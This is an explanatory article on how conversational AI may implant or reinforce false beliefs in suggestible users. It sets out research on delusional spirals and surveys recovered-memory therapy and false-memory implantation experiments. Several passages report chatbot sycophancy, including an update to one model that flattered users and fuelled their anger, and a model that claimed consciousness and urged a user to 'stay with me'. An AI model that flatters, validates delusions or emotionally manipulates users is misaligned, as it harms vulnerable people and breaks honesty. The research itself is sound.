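# How conversational AI can implant false beliefs in suggestible users, and which safeguards work

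## What it means to implant a belief, and how chatbots work

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People ask them about their health, relationships and past. Since 2025, news reports and court cases have described users who were convinced of false things after long exchanges with a chatbot. Psychologists had already spent decades studying how one person's suggestions can lead another to believe in, or even remember, events that never happened. Researchers now want to know how far those findings apply to chatbots, and what would protect the people most open to suggestion.

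In an invented case, Ruth, a thirty-four-year-old woman, tells a chatbot one evening that she has always felt uneasy about her childhood summers at her uncle's house. The chatbot replies sympathetically and suggests that something may have happened there. The next evening she says she can picture a closed door, and the chatbot describes this as a memory coming back. By the end of the week Ruth is sure that her uncle harmed her. The exchange doesn't show whether he did. Her unease may have a real cause, and a memory that returns after many years can be true, false or a mixture. If he did nothing, Ruth could have ended up with any of four different things.

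### Four outcomes

The smallest is a false detail in a real memory. Ruth did stay at the house and remembers a quarrel at dinner, but after the chats she also remembers her uncle locking the door that night, which nobody did. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes what a person remembers of it. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O’Mahony and Greene, 2024) describes the standard experiment. Participants witness an event, often on video, then receive wrong information about some of its details, and then report what they saw. Someone who watched a thief carry a spanner, and later read that it was a screwdriver, may remember seeing a screwdriver.

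A wholly false memory is the experience of remembering an entire event that did not occur. Ruth, for example, relives a particular night, with the dark hallway and her own fear. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, distinguish two components of remembering. Recollection is the sense of mentally reliving an event, and belief in occurrence is the conviction that it happened. A person can have either without the other. Everyone believes in their own birth without recollecting it, and some people vividly recollect events that they do not think took place.

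If Ruth is wrongly certain that her uncle harmed her but doesn't remember it happening, she has a false belief without a false memory. Experiments that measure belief and memory separately can find very different rates for the two. In *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency*, Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026) told adults that they had earlier reported a childhood event which they had in fact denied. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* that, among 25 people who read that they had once lost a toy, as many as 52% came to believe it. Before the researchers asked anyone to imagine the event, false memory rates ranged from 9.1% to 16% across the groups.

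Belief also tends to come before memory. Scoboria and colleagues argue that people do not search their minds for images of an event, or mistake such images for memories, until they find it at least slightly plausible that the event happened. When they recoded reports from 423 participants in eight experiments, they classed 30.4% as false memories and found that another 23% had accepted the event to some degree. The lack of a memory may make little difference to the harm that follows, since Ruth can accuse her uncle or break with her family based on the belief alone.

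A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with great conviction and keeps despite contrary evidence, and that their culture does not share. Ruth's belief is not a delusion as long as she would give it up on learning that her uncle lived abroad during those summers. It comes much closer to one if she decides that his passport stamps are forged and that her relatives and her employer are watching her. A delusion need not be fantastic. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual includes "non-bizarre" delusions, such as the false and unshakeable belief that a stranger is secretly in love with you. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) applies this category to a user who firmly believes that a chatbot loves them, despite repeated evidence against it and the loss of a marriage. The paper places such a belief at the lower end of the pathological range,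 though it describes the threshold between healthy and pathological belief as hard to draw.

Delusions are a symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality in which people may also hallucinate (see or hear things that others do not) or think in a disordered way. Psychosis has no single cause, according to *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Genetic risk, brain development and stress or trauma all contribute, and sleep deprivation, some medicines and drug misuse can also bring it on. Because there are so many possible causes, the popular phrase "AI psychosis" is too strong. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, says he prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the shorter phrase implies that the AI is the direct cause. The longer term, which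 is not a recognised diagnosis, covers psychosis that begins or worsens in connection with chatbot use.

Evidence about one of these outcomes is only weak evidence about the others. Brassil and colleagues note that even the various kinds of false memory correlate very weakly and probably have separate mechanisms. A person who easily picks up false details may not be prone to remembering whole events that never happened. An experiment in which a chatbot distorts eyewitness memory is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that chatbots cause delusions.

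### Suggestion and source monitoring

Ruth went from unease to certainty through suggestion, which is communication that leads someone to accept an idea without good grounds for it. This definition goes back to the psychologist William McDougall in 1919, quoted in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* (Biondi, Mazza and colleagues, 2020). If Ruth had changed her mind because she read a court record, she would have been persuaded by evidence. A question such as "What did he do after he closed the door?" offers no evidence and takes for granted that he closed a door and then did something.

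Suggestibility is how readily a person accepts suggestions, whether as a lasting trait or in a passing state. Biondi and colleagues credit the psychologist Ernest Hilgard with distinguishing suggestion, the influential message, from suggestibility, the difference between people who receive the same message in comparable circumstances. A bad outcome can come from a strong suggestion to an ordinary person or a faint one to a very suggestible person, and it is impossible to tell which from the outcome alone.

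Suggestion explains how Ruth might accept an idea, but not how the idea could come to feel like a memory. The usual explanation for that is an error in source monitoring, the process of judging whether a mental image or idea came from experience, imagination or another person. According to the theory that *Monitoring what is real* summarises, memories carry no label that records their source, so people infer it from a memory's features. For example, if someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, it probably came from the radio. Memories of real perceptions tend to have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events tend to keep traces of the mental effort that went into imagining them.

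The inference can fail. When Ruth tries to picture what lay behind the door, she forms an image, and each further attempt may add detail that makes it more like something she once saw. She may later recognise the image but forget that she made it in answer to a question on a screen. Scoboria and colleagues add that attributing a story to a participant's own family may lead the participant to apply a looser standard when judging whether an imagined scene is real. A chatbot that users regard as knowledgeable might have a similar effect, but that claim needs separate evidence.

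### Implanting and reinforcing

Implanting a belief means using suggestion to create a belief the person did not hold before, while reinforcing one means increasing their confidence in a belief they already had. Laboratory researchers can distinguish the two because they check what participants believe beforehand. Moldoveanu and colleagues surveyed 855 people and continued only with those who said the critical events had never happened to them.

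Real conversations can be harder to classify. Ruth described a feeling, and the chatbot was the first to suggest that something had happened to her, so her case is closer to implanting. If she had opened by writing that her uncle harmed her, and the chatbot had agreed, it would have been reinforcement. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) set out to test a theory of this second kind, in which the user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user's conviction grows, and the cycle repeats. A long exchange in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising this way is called a delusional spiral. In Mehta and colleagues' account, chatbot messages can affect what the user writes next ("belief reinforcement"), user messages can affect the chatbot's replies ("belief mirroring"), and each party's earlier messages also affect its own later ones.

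The distinction matters in practice because a chatbot that never introduced an unfounded idea could still do harm by endorsing those that users bring. Also, training a chatbot to agree less would not necessarily stop it from asking leading questions.

Implanting or reinforcing a false belief does not require intent. In the 1980s and 1990s, some patients came to remember abuse that had not happened because of suggestions from therapists who may have been sincerely trying to help. A chatbot can have similar effects without anyone wanting them, including the company that built it. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and said it had not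 intended these effects.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict how a piece of text will continue. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the first stage of training, called pre-training, with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first. The training process slightly adjusts the weights after each guess, and after a vast number of sentences the model predicts "right", "around" and "back" as likely endings. The weights store patterns rather than copies of the sentences.

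To write a reply, the model predicts one word (or part of a word), adds it to the text, and predicts the next. Several continuations are usually plausible, and the model chooses among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. A single alarming transcript therefore shows that a model can produce a certain reply, but not how often it would. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, which are often but not always true.

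A second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into something that behaves like an assistant. OpenAI says it first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" rates them, and training changes the weights so that higher-rated replies become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Ratings of this sort can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

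The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, then adds written instructions, called a system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the apps for Claude, the company's chatbot, place these instructions at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. The operator of a companion chatbot, one that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, can instead instruct the model to play a devoted partner. Operators can change these instructions quickly, without retraining the model. OpenAI first responded to the faulty GPT-4o update with a new system prompt late on a Sunday night, and began fully withdrawing the update the next day.

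The model generates each reply from the system prompt and the conversation so far, so its earlier replies influence later ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a test that used this effect. The company gave new models the openings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, as though the new models had written those replies. Such a start makes it harder to change direction, which the company compares to steering a ship that is already moving. Once the chatbot has told Ruth that the closed door is a memory, that statement is part of the text from which it generates every later reply.

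Some chatbots also carry notes from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details and a summary that it keeps updating, and users can inspect, correct or switch off much of this. This "memory" is stored text that the system can supply to the model. If a guess on Tuesday led to a note that Ruth "is recovering memories of childhood abuse", the chatbot would treat it as background fact on Friday. OpenAI has seen this feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a general increase.

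### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct test of whether chatbots cause delusions would be to vary a chatbot's behaviour under controlled conditions and see who becomes delusional, but Mehta and colleagues point out that this would be unethical. Researchers rely instead on four kinds of less direct evidence.

**Experiments on people** randomly assign participants to different conditions and compare the results, so they can show that a suggestion caused a change. Ethical limits keep them mild and usually short. Moldoveanu and colleagues used a lost toy and a near-drowning as the suggested events and followed people for about a week. Their final sample of 103 was smaller than planned, and Dolan reports that some participants may have actually experienced the event but forgotten it when they first answered. Experiments like this show that suggestion can produce false beliefs, but they don't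 measure how often this happens in everyday life and cannot ethically be extended to psychosis.

**Simulations** involve no person whose beliefs could change. Some are mathematical. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still drive that user into a spiral. This proves that a spiral is possible under the paper's assumptions, but not that people meet those assumptions. Other simulations test real chatbots in staged conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one assessor noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and urged the user to "stay with me", while another found that the later GPT-5 avoided claiming consciousness and calmed the user's more delusional impulses. Such tests are good for comparing chatbots, but they don't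 show what a real person would have come to believe, and their results go out of date quickly as companies replace their models.

**Conversation records** show what real users and chatbots wrote to each other. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people, whom they found through media contacts and a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them. Because the people were recruited this way, the sample can show how delusional conversations unfold but not how common they are. To investigate causation, the team tested whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. If they do, that is better evidence than a simple correlation, but something outside the transcript, such as a week without sleep, could still be driving the user's messages. Human raters also agreed only moderately on which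 messages endorsed a delusion, which makes the labels less reliable. Anthropic studied a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations, which is better suited to estimating how common a pattern is, but it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

**Clinical records** contain the judgement of a professional who examined the patient, so they can establish that someone was psychotic, which a transcript alone cannot. They omit people who never sought care, and they mention chatbots only if the subject came up and the clinician wrote it down. They also don't establish whether chatbot use contributed to the illness or resulted from it. Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are a sign of the mania, not a cause, and the same may sometimes be true of heavy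 chatbot use. Chatbot use may also worsen an episode, or make one that was coming anyway start sooner. UCSF Magazine reports that Sarma's group is now asking psychiatric patients for their chatbot logs, which would give researchers both the conversations and the clinical history of the same person.

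## How therapy produced false memories of abuse

The best-documented cases of suggestion changing people's beliefs about their own past come from psychotherapy. In the 1980s and 1990s, mainly in the United States, many adults who had sought help for depression, eating disorders and other problems came to remember childhood abuse that they had not remembered before. Some of these memories may well have been true, but others cannot have been. In Missouri, Beth Rutherford came to remember, under a church counsellor's guidance, that her father had raped her for years and twice made her pregnant. A medical examination later showed that she had never been pregnant, and she received a $1 million settlement.

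### The theory and the techniques

Therapists who searched for hidden memories of abuse relied on the theory of repression, which says that the mind can push a traumatic memory out of awareness for years and that the person can later recall it in detail. Patihis and Pendergrast, in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy*, trace the theory to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud in 1895, and some of its roots to earlier French hypnotists. A repressed memory supposedly survives, unlike a forgotten one, but the person doesn't know it is there and so isn't deliberately avoiding it. If a buried memory causes a patient's symptoms, recovering it should help to cure them. The theory also makes abuse very hard to rule out, since a patient who remembers none may have repressed it.

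Popular books spread the idea well beyond the clinic. The most influential was *The Courage to Heal* (1988) by Ellen Bass and Laura Davis. According to *Repressed Memory Versus False Memory*, Bass taught creative writing, Davis was a student in one of her workshops, and neither was a licensed therapist. Their book told readers that if they had a feeling that something abusive had happened, "it probably did", even if they could recall no specific incident (quoted in Tavris and McNally, 2026, *The Life and Death and Life of Repressed Memories*).

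Therapists tried to recover memories in several ways. In hypnotic regression, the therapist brought the patient into a state of focused attention, in which people respond more readily to suggestion, and asked them to return to an earlier age. In guided imagery, the patient pictured a scene that the therapist described or prompted. Some therapists interpreted dreams as traces of real events, and some questioned patients who had been given sodium amytal, a sedative popularly known as a "truth serum". *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) also lists long rumination and plain instructions to remember.

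These techniques all encourage the patient to form mental images and expect them to be memories, which makes source-monitoring errors more likely. Imagining an event can by itself make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. In *Remembering what did not happen*, a review of research on hypnosis, Leo, Bruno and Proietti (2025) advise caution with regression and guided imagery because both can unintentionally produce false memories.

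Many of the memories that emerged in therapy involved satanic cults, torture and murder, and Radcliffe and Patihis regard most of these as false. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, a leading critic of the practice, wrote in *Remembering Dangerously* (1995) that people were being accused and even imprisoned because of memories that had not existed before therapy. By May 1994 the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, an organisation formed by accused parents, had received 13,000 calls in just over two years from families who felt wrongly accused, though some of the accusations may have been true.

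### The Ramona case

In September 1989 Holly Ramona, a nineteen-year-old student with bulimia and depression, began seeing Marche Isabella, a family counsellor in Irvine, California. The California Court of Appeal recounted the events in *Ramona v. Superior Court* (1997). Before treatment began, Isabella told Holly's mother that up to 80% of people with eating disorders had suffered sexual abuse. The mother then asked Holly whether her father, Gary, had abused her, and Holly did not say he had. At the first session Isabella also asked Holly about sexual abuse, and said that 60 to 80% of her patients with eating disorders had been abused in some way. Holly again reported none. Several weeks later she joined Isabella's therapy group, where some of the other women had histories of sexual abuse.

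During the winter break her father gave her a look that disturbed her. In January 1990, on the drive back to university, she began to see flashes of images from when she was between five and eight. In one of them her father sat next to her in bed and rubbed her thigh. She compared the images to a "freeze frame" and could not remember what came before or after. In some she saw her own face, which people do not normally see during an event. At this point she did not know whether the images were memories.

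A woman from the group then told Holly that her own interview under sodium amytal had confirmed she had been sexually abused. Isabella assured Holly that only people trained to lie under the drug could do so, and Holly asked for the same procedure. In March 1990 Isabella and a psychiatrist, Richard Rose, interviewed her in hospital without recording the interview. When Holly heard afterwards what she had said, she told Isabella, Rose, her mother and a nurse that she wasn't entirely convinced it was true. They assured her that she had not lied. She became certain that her father had molested her and confronted him. Her parents divorced and her father lost his job.

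Holly testified that the only new incident to come up under the drug was the rape of her grandmother by her grandmother's brothers, which nobody could confirm, though Isabella's notes of the session also record scenes of rape by Gary. On Holly's account, the interview and the reassurance mainly made her more certain of images she already had. In the terms of Scoboria and colleagues, recollection came first and belief followed. In 1992, two years after she became certain, she began to have new flashbacks of being abused between the ages of twelve and sixteen.

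Gary Ramona sued the therapists and the hospital for $8 million, and in May 1994 a jury awarded him $500,000. The jurors found that the therapists had "negligently reinforced" false memories, a narrower finding than that they had planted them (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The foreman told the Associated Press that the jury did not think Isabella or Rose had acted maliciously (Roanoke Times, 1994). Holly said after the verdict that she still had no doubts.

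Holly's own lawsuit against her father, Gary, ended in 1997, when the appeal court ruled that she could not testify about the alleged abuse. California courts admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if specialists generally accept the technique as reliable, and the court found no such acceptance of amytal interviews. The psychiatrist Martin Orne, testifying for Gary, said that statements made under amytal were no more reliable than a drunk person's, and that the drug makes patients more open to the interviewer's cues. Holly's own expert agreed that the procedure raises the risk of contaminating memory. Because Holly had been unsure before the interview and sure after it, the judges concluded that no court could reasonably separate her earlier memories from the interview's effects. They declined to decide whether repression exists. Neither case proves that the abuse didn't happen,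 but there was no other substantial evidence that it did.

### From complaint to memory

Ramona follows a common pattern. Radcliffe and Patihis describe an eleven-point "hypothesized path of false memory creation" set out by the psychologist Steven Jay Lynn and colleagues. It starts with a cultural belief that abuse lies behind psychological problems and that people repress traumatic memories. This belief gives a patient who holds it reason to wonder whether abuse caused an unexplained symptom, and gives a therapist who shares it reason to ask about abuse.

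The therapist then supports the belief, which can be done without accusing anyone. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review by Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, notes that therapists might plausibly mention how many of their patients had suffered sexual abuse, or say that a patient's symptoms make abuse likely. Isabella did the first when she cited percentages. A percentage could make abuse seem plausible enough for Holly to start searching for it, though even an accurate one would not have shown what happened to her.

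The therapist next tries to break through the supposed amnesia, usually by having the patient imagine the abuse. Most therapists of the period left no recordings, so the best view of this step comes from a later Italian case. Otgaar, Curci and colleagues (2022), in *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories*, analysed videotapes of 14 sessions in 2016 with a teenager they call Sara. Social workers had told her that a friend of her father's abused her when she was small. She had no memory of it, only a blurred image of herself in a pink dress on a sofa beside the man, and she didn't know what the image meant. The therapist asked whether this was the friend who had put his hands on her in a disturbing way, and she said yes. Over the sessions she added the man's face and his hand, and she came to describe the image as "like a short movie". Eventually she began to confuse the friend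 with her father. A trial court convicted the therapist in 2021. That was a first-instance ruling and may not be final, but the transcripts show that leading questions preceded the changes in her account.

Someone still has to confirm the images. For Holly, the people at her bedside did so. Other patients found support in groups whose members had recovered similar memories and treated doubt as denial. Lynn Carl, who sued her therapists in Texas, alleged much cruder pressure. According to Psychiatric News, she said they had told her she would not regain her health or leave the hospital unless she kept recovering memories.

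Finally, the memory becomes part of a new account of the person's life. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (2025), a review of research on people who later withdrew their claims, found that therapy had helped some of them build a false story that explained their mental health problems. Such a story is hard to give up because it makes sense of years of distress. A patient who has broken with her family because of it also no longer hears from the people most likely to contradict it.

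The British Psychological Society's *False memories of childhood abuse* points out that court cases do not always involve a therapist who sets out to suggest abuse to an unsuspecting client. Some people read about repression first and bring the idea to therapy themselves.

### Retractions and the professional response

Many people who retracted recovered memories of abuse recall a therapist telling them they had repressed it. One was Sheri Storm, who after months of therapy remembered satanic rituals and abuse by her father, and later learned that other patients of the same therapist remembered similar things. Time's *Repressed-Memory Therapy* reported that Margaret Singer, a specialist in cults and influence, interviewed 50 people who had given up recovered memories of incest or ritual abuse. Retractions are useful evidence about what happened in therapy, but they don't settle what happened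 in childhood, because people can also be persuaded to give up true memories.

The lawsuits made therapists more careful. After the Ramona verdict, one California family counsellor told the Associated Press that the profession would have to avoid leading clients towards memories of molestation. The head of the state's association of family therapists worried that therapists could no longer put the patient first if people mentioned in a session could sue. The American Psychological Association, headed by Ronald Fox, appointed a committee to examine the evidence. Fox accepted that people can come to believe memories that someone suggested to them, even inadvertently. He also accepted that trauma can make people forget large parts of an experience and remember them later.

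Mainstream professional associations do not recommend therapy designed to recover memories, according to Wikipedia's *Recovered-memory therapy*. But psychiatry's diagnostic manual still recognises dissociative amnesia, a condition that closely resembles repression.

### How many people recovered memories in therapy

Court cases are a poor guide to how often this happened, because few families sue. In 2017 Patihis and Pendergrast surveyed the general public instead. They recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and advertised the survey as "Life Experiences" to avoid attracting people with a special interest in repression. After exclusions they had 2,326 respondents, whose ages were distributed much like those of US adults. Those who had been in therapy answered two main questions: whether the therapist had ever discussed the possibility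 that they had repressed memories of childhood abuse, and whether they had come to remember abuse they had no previous memory of.

Of the 1,082 people who had been in therapy, 217 said their therapist had raised the possibility of repression, and 122 had recovered memories of abuse. Those 122 made up 5.2% of the whole sample, or 4.0% after weighting for gender, race and ethnicity. People whose therapist had discussed repression were about 20 times as likely to recover memories as those whose therapist had not (46.5% compared with 2.3%).

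Some details don't fit the standard history. Only eight of the 122 had recovered a memory through hypnosis and eleven through guided imagery, while 48 reported flashbacks. More people had remembered emotional or physical abuse than sexual abuse, and only two had remembered satanic abuse. Recovering memories was most common among those who started therapy in the early 1990s (17.9%), but 8.9% of those who started between 2015 and 2017 also did so. Fifty-two people had cut off contact with relatives because of the memories, and 27 of them had not resumed it. Only nine of the 122 no longer believed their memories were accurate.

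The survey could not check what had happened to anyone, so the 4% figure does not estimate how many people have false memories. The twentyfold difference is also a correlation. Patihis and Pendergrast acknowledge that patients may have brought up repression themselves, and a patient who has just recovered a memory is likely to discuss repression with the therapist.

Gail Goodman and two colleagues raised further objections in *False Memories and True Memories of Childhood Trauma*. They questioned whether people who answer paid online surveys represent the country, and suggested that respondents might be unusually interested in psychology or might not know what type of therapy they had received. They also thought that some respondents had always remembered the events but had pushed them out of mind, or had only later come to see them as abuse. They argued that failing to ask about childhood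 trauma carries greater risks than creating false memories.

Patihis and Pendergrast replied in *Reports of Recovered Memories in Therapy, Informed Consent, and Generalizability*. They cited research that had found good data quality on Mechanical Turk, and noted that anyone trying to finish quickly had reason to answer "no", because a "yes" led to more questions. They had also found similar rates in a separate sample of students. They agreed that future surveys should separate reinterpretation from the recovery of unknown events. They did not object to therapists asking about abuse that a client has always remembered, but held that therapists should not suggest that a client might have repressed memories of abuse.

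The reply is more convincing about the quality of the answers than about how well the respondents represent the population. About 40% of them came from just two states, New Jersey and Virginia, and the survey relied on people's memories of conversations, some of them decades old. The survey is good evidence that recovering memories in therapy was not rare and often went along with talk of repression, but a precise national figure would need a random sample.

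### Does repression exist?

Sceptics of repression accept that child abuse is common. *False Memory and Buridans Ass*, a reply to two of them, quotes their statement that such abuse is "more widespread and horrific" than the creation of false memories about it. A gap in remembering does not make a memory false, since some recovered memories have independent corroboration. A memory that someone has always had can also be wrong. The two sides disagree about whether trauma itself can block a memory, and whether therapy can then retrieve it accurately.

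Strong emotion usually strengthens memory, which is the main argument against a mechanism that blocks traumatic memories. People with post-traumatic stress disorder tend to remember their traumas all too well. A King's College London study, described in GMJ News' *Childhood trauma memories remain stable over time* (2026), found that memories of childhood maltreatment were largely stable, though they fluctuated more when people first reported them as children.

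Defenders of repression cite a 2001 laboratory study in which people who tried not to think of certain words later remembered them less well. Another team could not replicate the result, and deliberately suppressing a word is very different from unconsciously losing memories of years of abuse. Defenders also cite a 1994 study by Linda Williams, in which around 38% of people with documented histories of abuse did not report it when asked about it later. This finding is serious because the abuse was on record, but people can fail to report an event without having repressed it. Some may have been embarrassed to mention the abuse, been too young at the time to form a lasting memory, or forgotten it in the ordinary way.

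Ordinary forgetting and reinterpretation can also explain how someone recovers a true memory without having repressed it. A child may find an incident confusing rather than terrifying, not think about it for years, and recognise it as abuse only when reminded of it as an adult. This could feel much like recovering a repressed memory.

Many clinicians now speak of dissociative amnesia, an inability to recall traumatic or stressful events. Its supporters say that trauma causes dissociation, a detachment from one's experience or sense of self, which can make memories inaccessible. Critics reply that the concept is repression under another name, and that a correlation between trauma and feelings of detachment doesn't show that the mind has blocked any particular memory. On the evidence so far, the critics' case against this mechanism is stronger. That is a reason not to search for hidden memories,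 but it doesn't justify dismissing a person who reports one.

### What therapists believe now

Belief in repression persisted after the lawsuits. A review of 21 international surveys, cited by Radcliffe and Patihis, found that 61% of clinical psychologists believed in it in the 1990s and 76% in surveys since 2010. The surveys used different samples, so the rise may not be real, but there is little sign of a decline. In Radcliffe and Patihis's own survey of 178 UK mental health professionals, more than 78% expressed some belief in repression and more than 84% in dissociative amnesia. Researchers tend to be more doubtful. In a US survey published in 2014, 60% of practising clinicians but only 19% of clinical psychology researchers agreed to some extent that people often repress traumatic memories.

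Therapists' beliefs about memory affect what they do. Half of the Italian cognitive behavioural therapists and trainees who answered a question on the subject said they sometimes told patients that they might have traumatic memories they were unaware of. Those who did so more often also tended to report more patients recovering new memories. Among 258 German psychotherapists, 78% had had at least one patient who recovered new memories in therapy. Some of those who used recovery techniques still relied on dream interpretation or on a hypnotic method that traces a present feeling back to an earlier event, and few doubted that the memories were genuine.

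## How often experiments succeed in planting a false memory

Court cases and surveys about therapy usually can't show whether a recovered memory is accurate, because there is no independent record of the patient's childhood. Experiments can fill part of this gap. In misinformation experiments, researchers show people an event and then mislead them about a detail, so they know exactly what each person saw. In implantation experiments, researchers invent a childhood event and try to lead an adult to remember it. Published success rates for implantation range from 0% to 70%, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a memory.

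### Changing a detail with a question

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated about 40 miles an hour on average, while those who read "contacted" estimated about 32.

That result alone does not show that anyone's memory changed, since a student who was unsure of the speed might have taken the verb as a hint. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students, who all watched the same film of an accident. Fifty answered a question about speed that used "smashed", fifty answered one that used "hit", and fifty weren't asked about speed. A week later, they all said whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said they had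 seen it, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group that wasn't asked about speed.

The usual explanation is a source-monitoring error. "Smashed" implies a violent crash, and violent crashes usually break glass. After a week the student has one overall impression of the accident, drawn partly from the film and partly from the question, and can't reliably separate the two. In the comparison group, which had read no leading verb, 12% of students also reported glass, so the word "smashed" accounts for only about 20 of the 32 percentage points. The best-known implantation experiments have no comparison group of this kind.

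Researchers have since replaced the questioner with a chatbot. But everyone in a misinformation experiment witnesses a real event, so researchers need a different method to test whether suggestion can create a memory of an entire event that never happened.

### Planting a whole event

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, tried to plant a memory of an entire event. According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a parent or older sibling of each of the 24 students supplied three true stories from when the student was between four and six. The relative also described the family's usual shopping trips and confirmed that the student had not been lost in a mall at around age five. Loftus and Pickrell used these details to write a fourth, false story, in which the student got lost while shopping at about that age, cried, was helped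 by an elderly woman and found the family again.

The students received a booklet that presented all four stories as coming from their relative, and wrote down what they remembered of each. An interviewer asked for more detail one to two weeks later, and again one to two weeks after that. Loftus and Pickrell judged that six of the 24 students (25%) remembered the invented event at least in part. They called this an "existence proof" that people can be led to remember events that never happened, and said that they could not estimate how many people could be misled in this way.

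The procedure encourages each step from suggestion to false memory. The event seems plausible because a relative supposedly described it, and few people expect a relative to make up a childhood event. The names of real shops and siblings help participants imagine the scene. An interviewer who keeps asking for more puts gentle social pressure on them to produce something, and each attempt makes the image more familiar. By the last interview, they have to judge whether the image dates from childhood or from the previous week.

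Other researchers varied the event and the amount of pressure. Ira Hyman and colleagues suggested unusual mishaps, such as spilling a punch bowl over a bride's parents. No one recalled the mishap at the first interview, but about a quarter did by the third. Stephen Porter and colleagues suggested frightening events, such as a serious animal attack, and told students who could not remember the event to picture the scene and think about it every night. By the third interview, 26% had a complete false memory and another 30% a partial one. Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 participants a doctored photograph of a childhood balloon ride, and half came to remember the ride clearly or in part.

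The highest rate comes from a 2015 experiment by Shaw and Porter, who reported that 70% of students had developed rich false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. Wade and two colleagues later rescored the transcripts, separating students who seemed to remember the crime from those who only accepted that it had happened or speculated about it, and found a rate of 26% to 30%.

### Pooling the experiments

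Scoboria and colleagues found that research teams had defined false memories differently. Some counted anyone who claimed to remember the event, while others required new details or a high enough score on a rating scale. An average of the published rates would mean little, so Scoboria and colleagues rescored the original transcripts of 423 participants by a single standard. They counted a report as a false memory if the person clearly accepted that the event had happened, described some mental image of it, and added something the researchers had not suggested. They did not count anyone who denied remembering the event at the end, however vivid the description.

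The resulting 30.4% combines memories of very different strength. The raters classed 11.1% of participants as having "robust" false memories, 10.8% as having "full" ones and 8.5% as having "partial" ones. Another 10.4% described the event vividly but said they had no memory of it, in addition to the 23% who accepted it to some degree without remembering it. The remaining 36% showed no sign of accepting the suggestion.

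The false memory rate varied considerably with the procedure. It was 39.6% when the suggestion included personal details, such as the name of the participant's real teacher, and 24.0% when it did not. It was 37.3% when researchers asked people to imagine the event and 19.0% when they did not. The rate was somewhat lower with photographs (25.9%) than without them (33.6%), possibly because a picture leaves people less to imagine. Among the 89 people who received personal details and imagined the event but saw no photograph of it, the rate was 46.1%.

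These comparisons are suggestive, not conclusive, because the 423 people were not randomly assigned to the different procedures and the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the event suggested. The overall rate also depends on the mix of experiments. Some conditions were controls that the researchers expected to produce few false memories, which lowers the rate, but experiments that worked are more likely to be published, which raises it. The transcripts of four other experiments, including the original mall study, no longer existed. The published rates for those four averaged 39.5%, though each experiment defined a false memory in its own way.

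Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews were more sceptical in their earlier paper, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*. They estimated that implantation gives 47% of people some experience of recollecting the event, but that only 15% have a full memory, which they are confident is accurate. Scoboria and colleagues objected that this treats an average across very different experiments as a limit on what can happen in real life. The objection is fair, but the two groups' figures are closer than their disagreement suggests, since Scoboria and colleagues' own "full" and "robust" categories add up to only 22%.

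### The Irish replication

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the mall study in Ireland with 123 people and published their plans in advance. One participant read that at age five she had run ahead to the sweets aisle of a shop in Charleville, lost her mother and cried until an elderly lady helped her. The interviews took place by video. If a participant remembered nothing, the interviewer could say, "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

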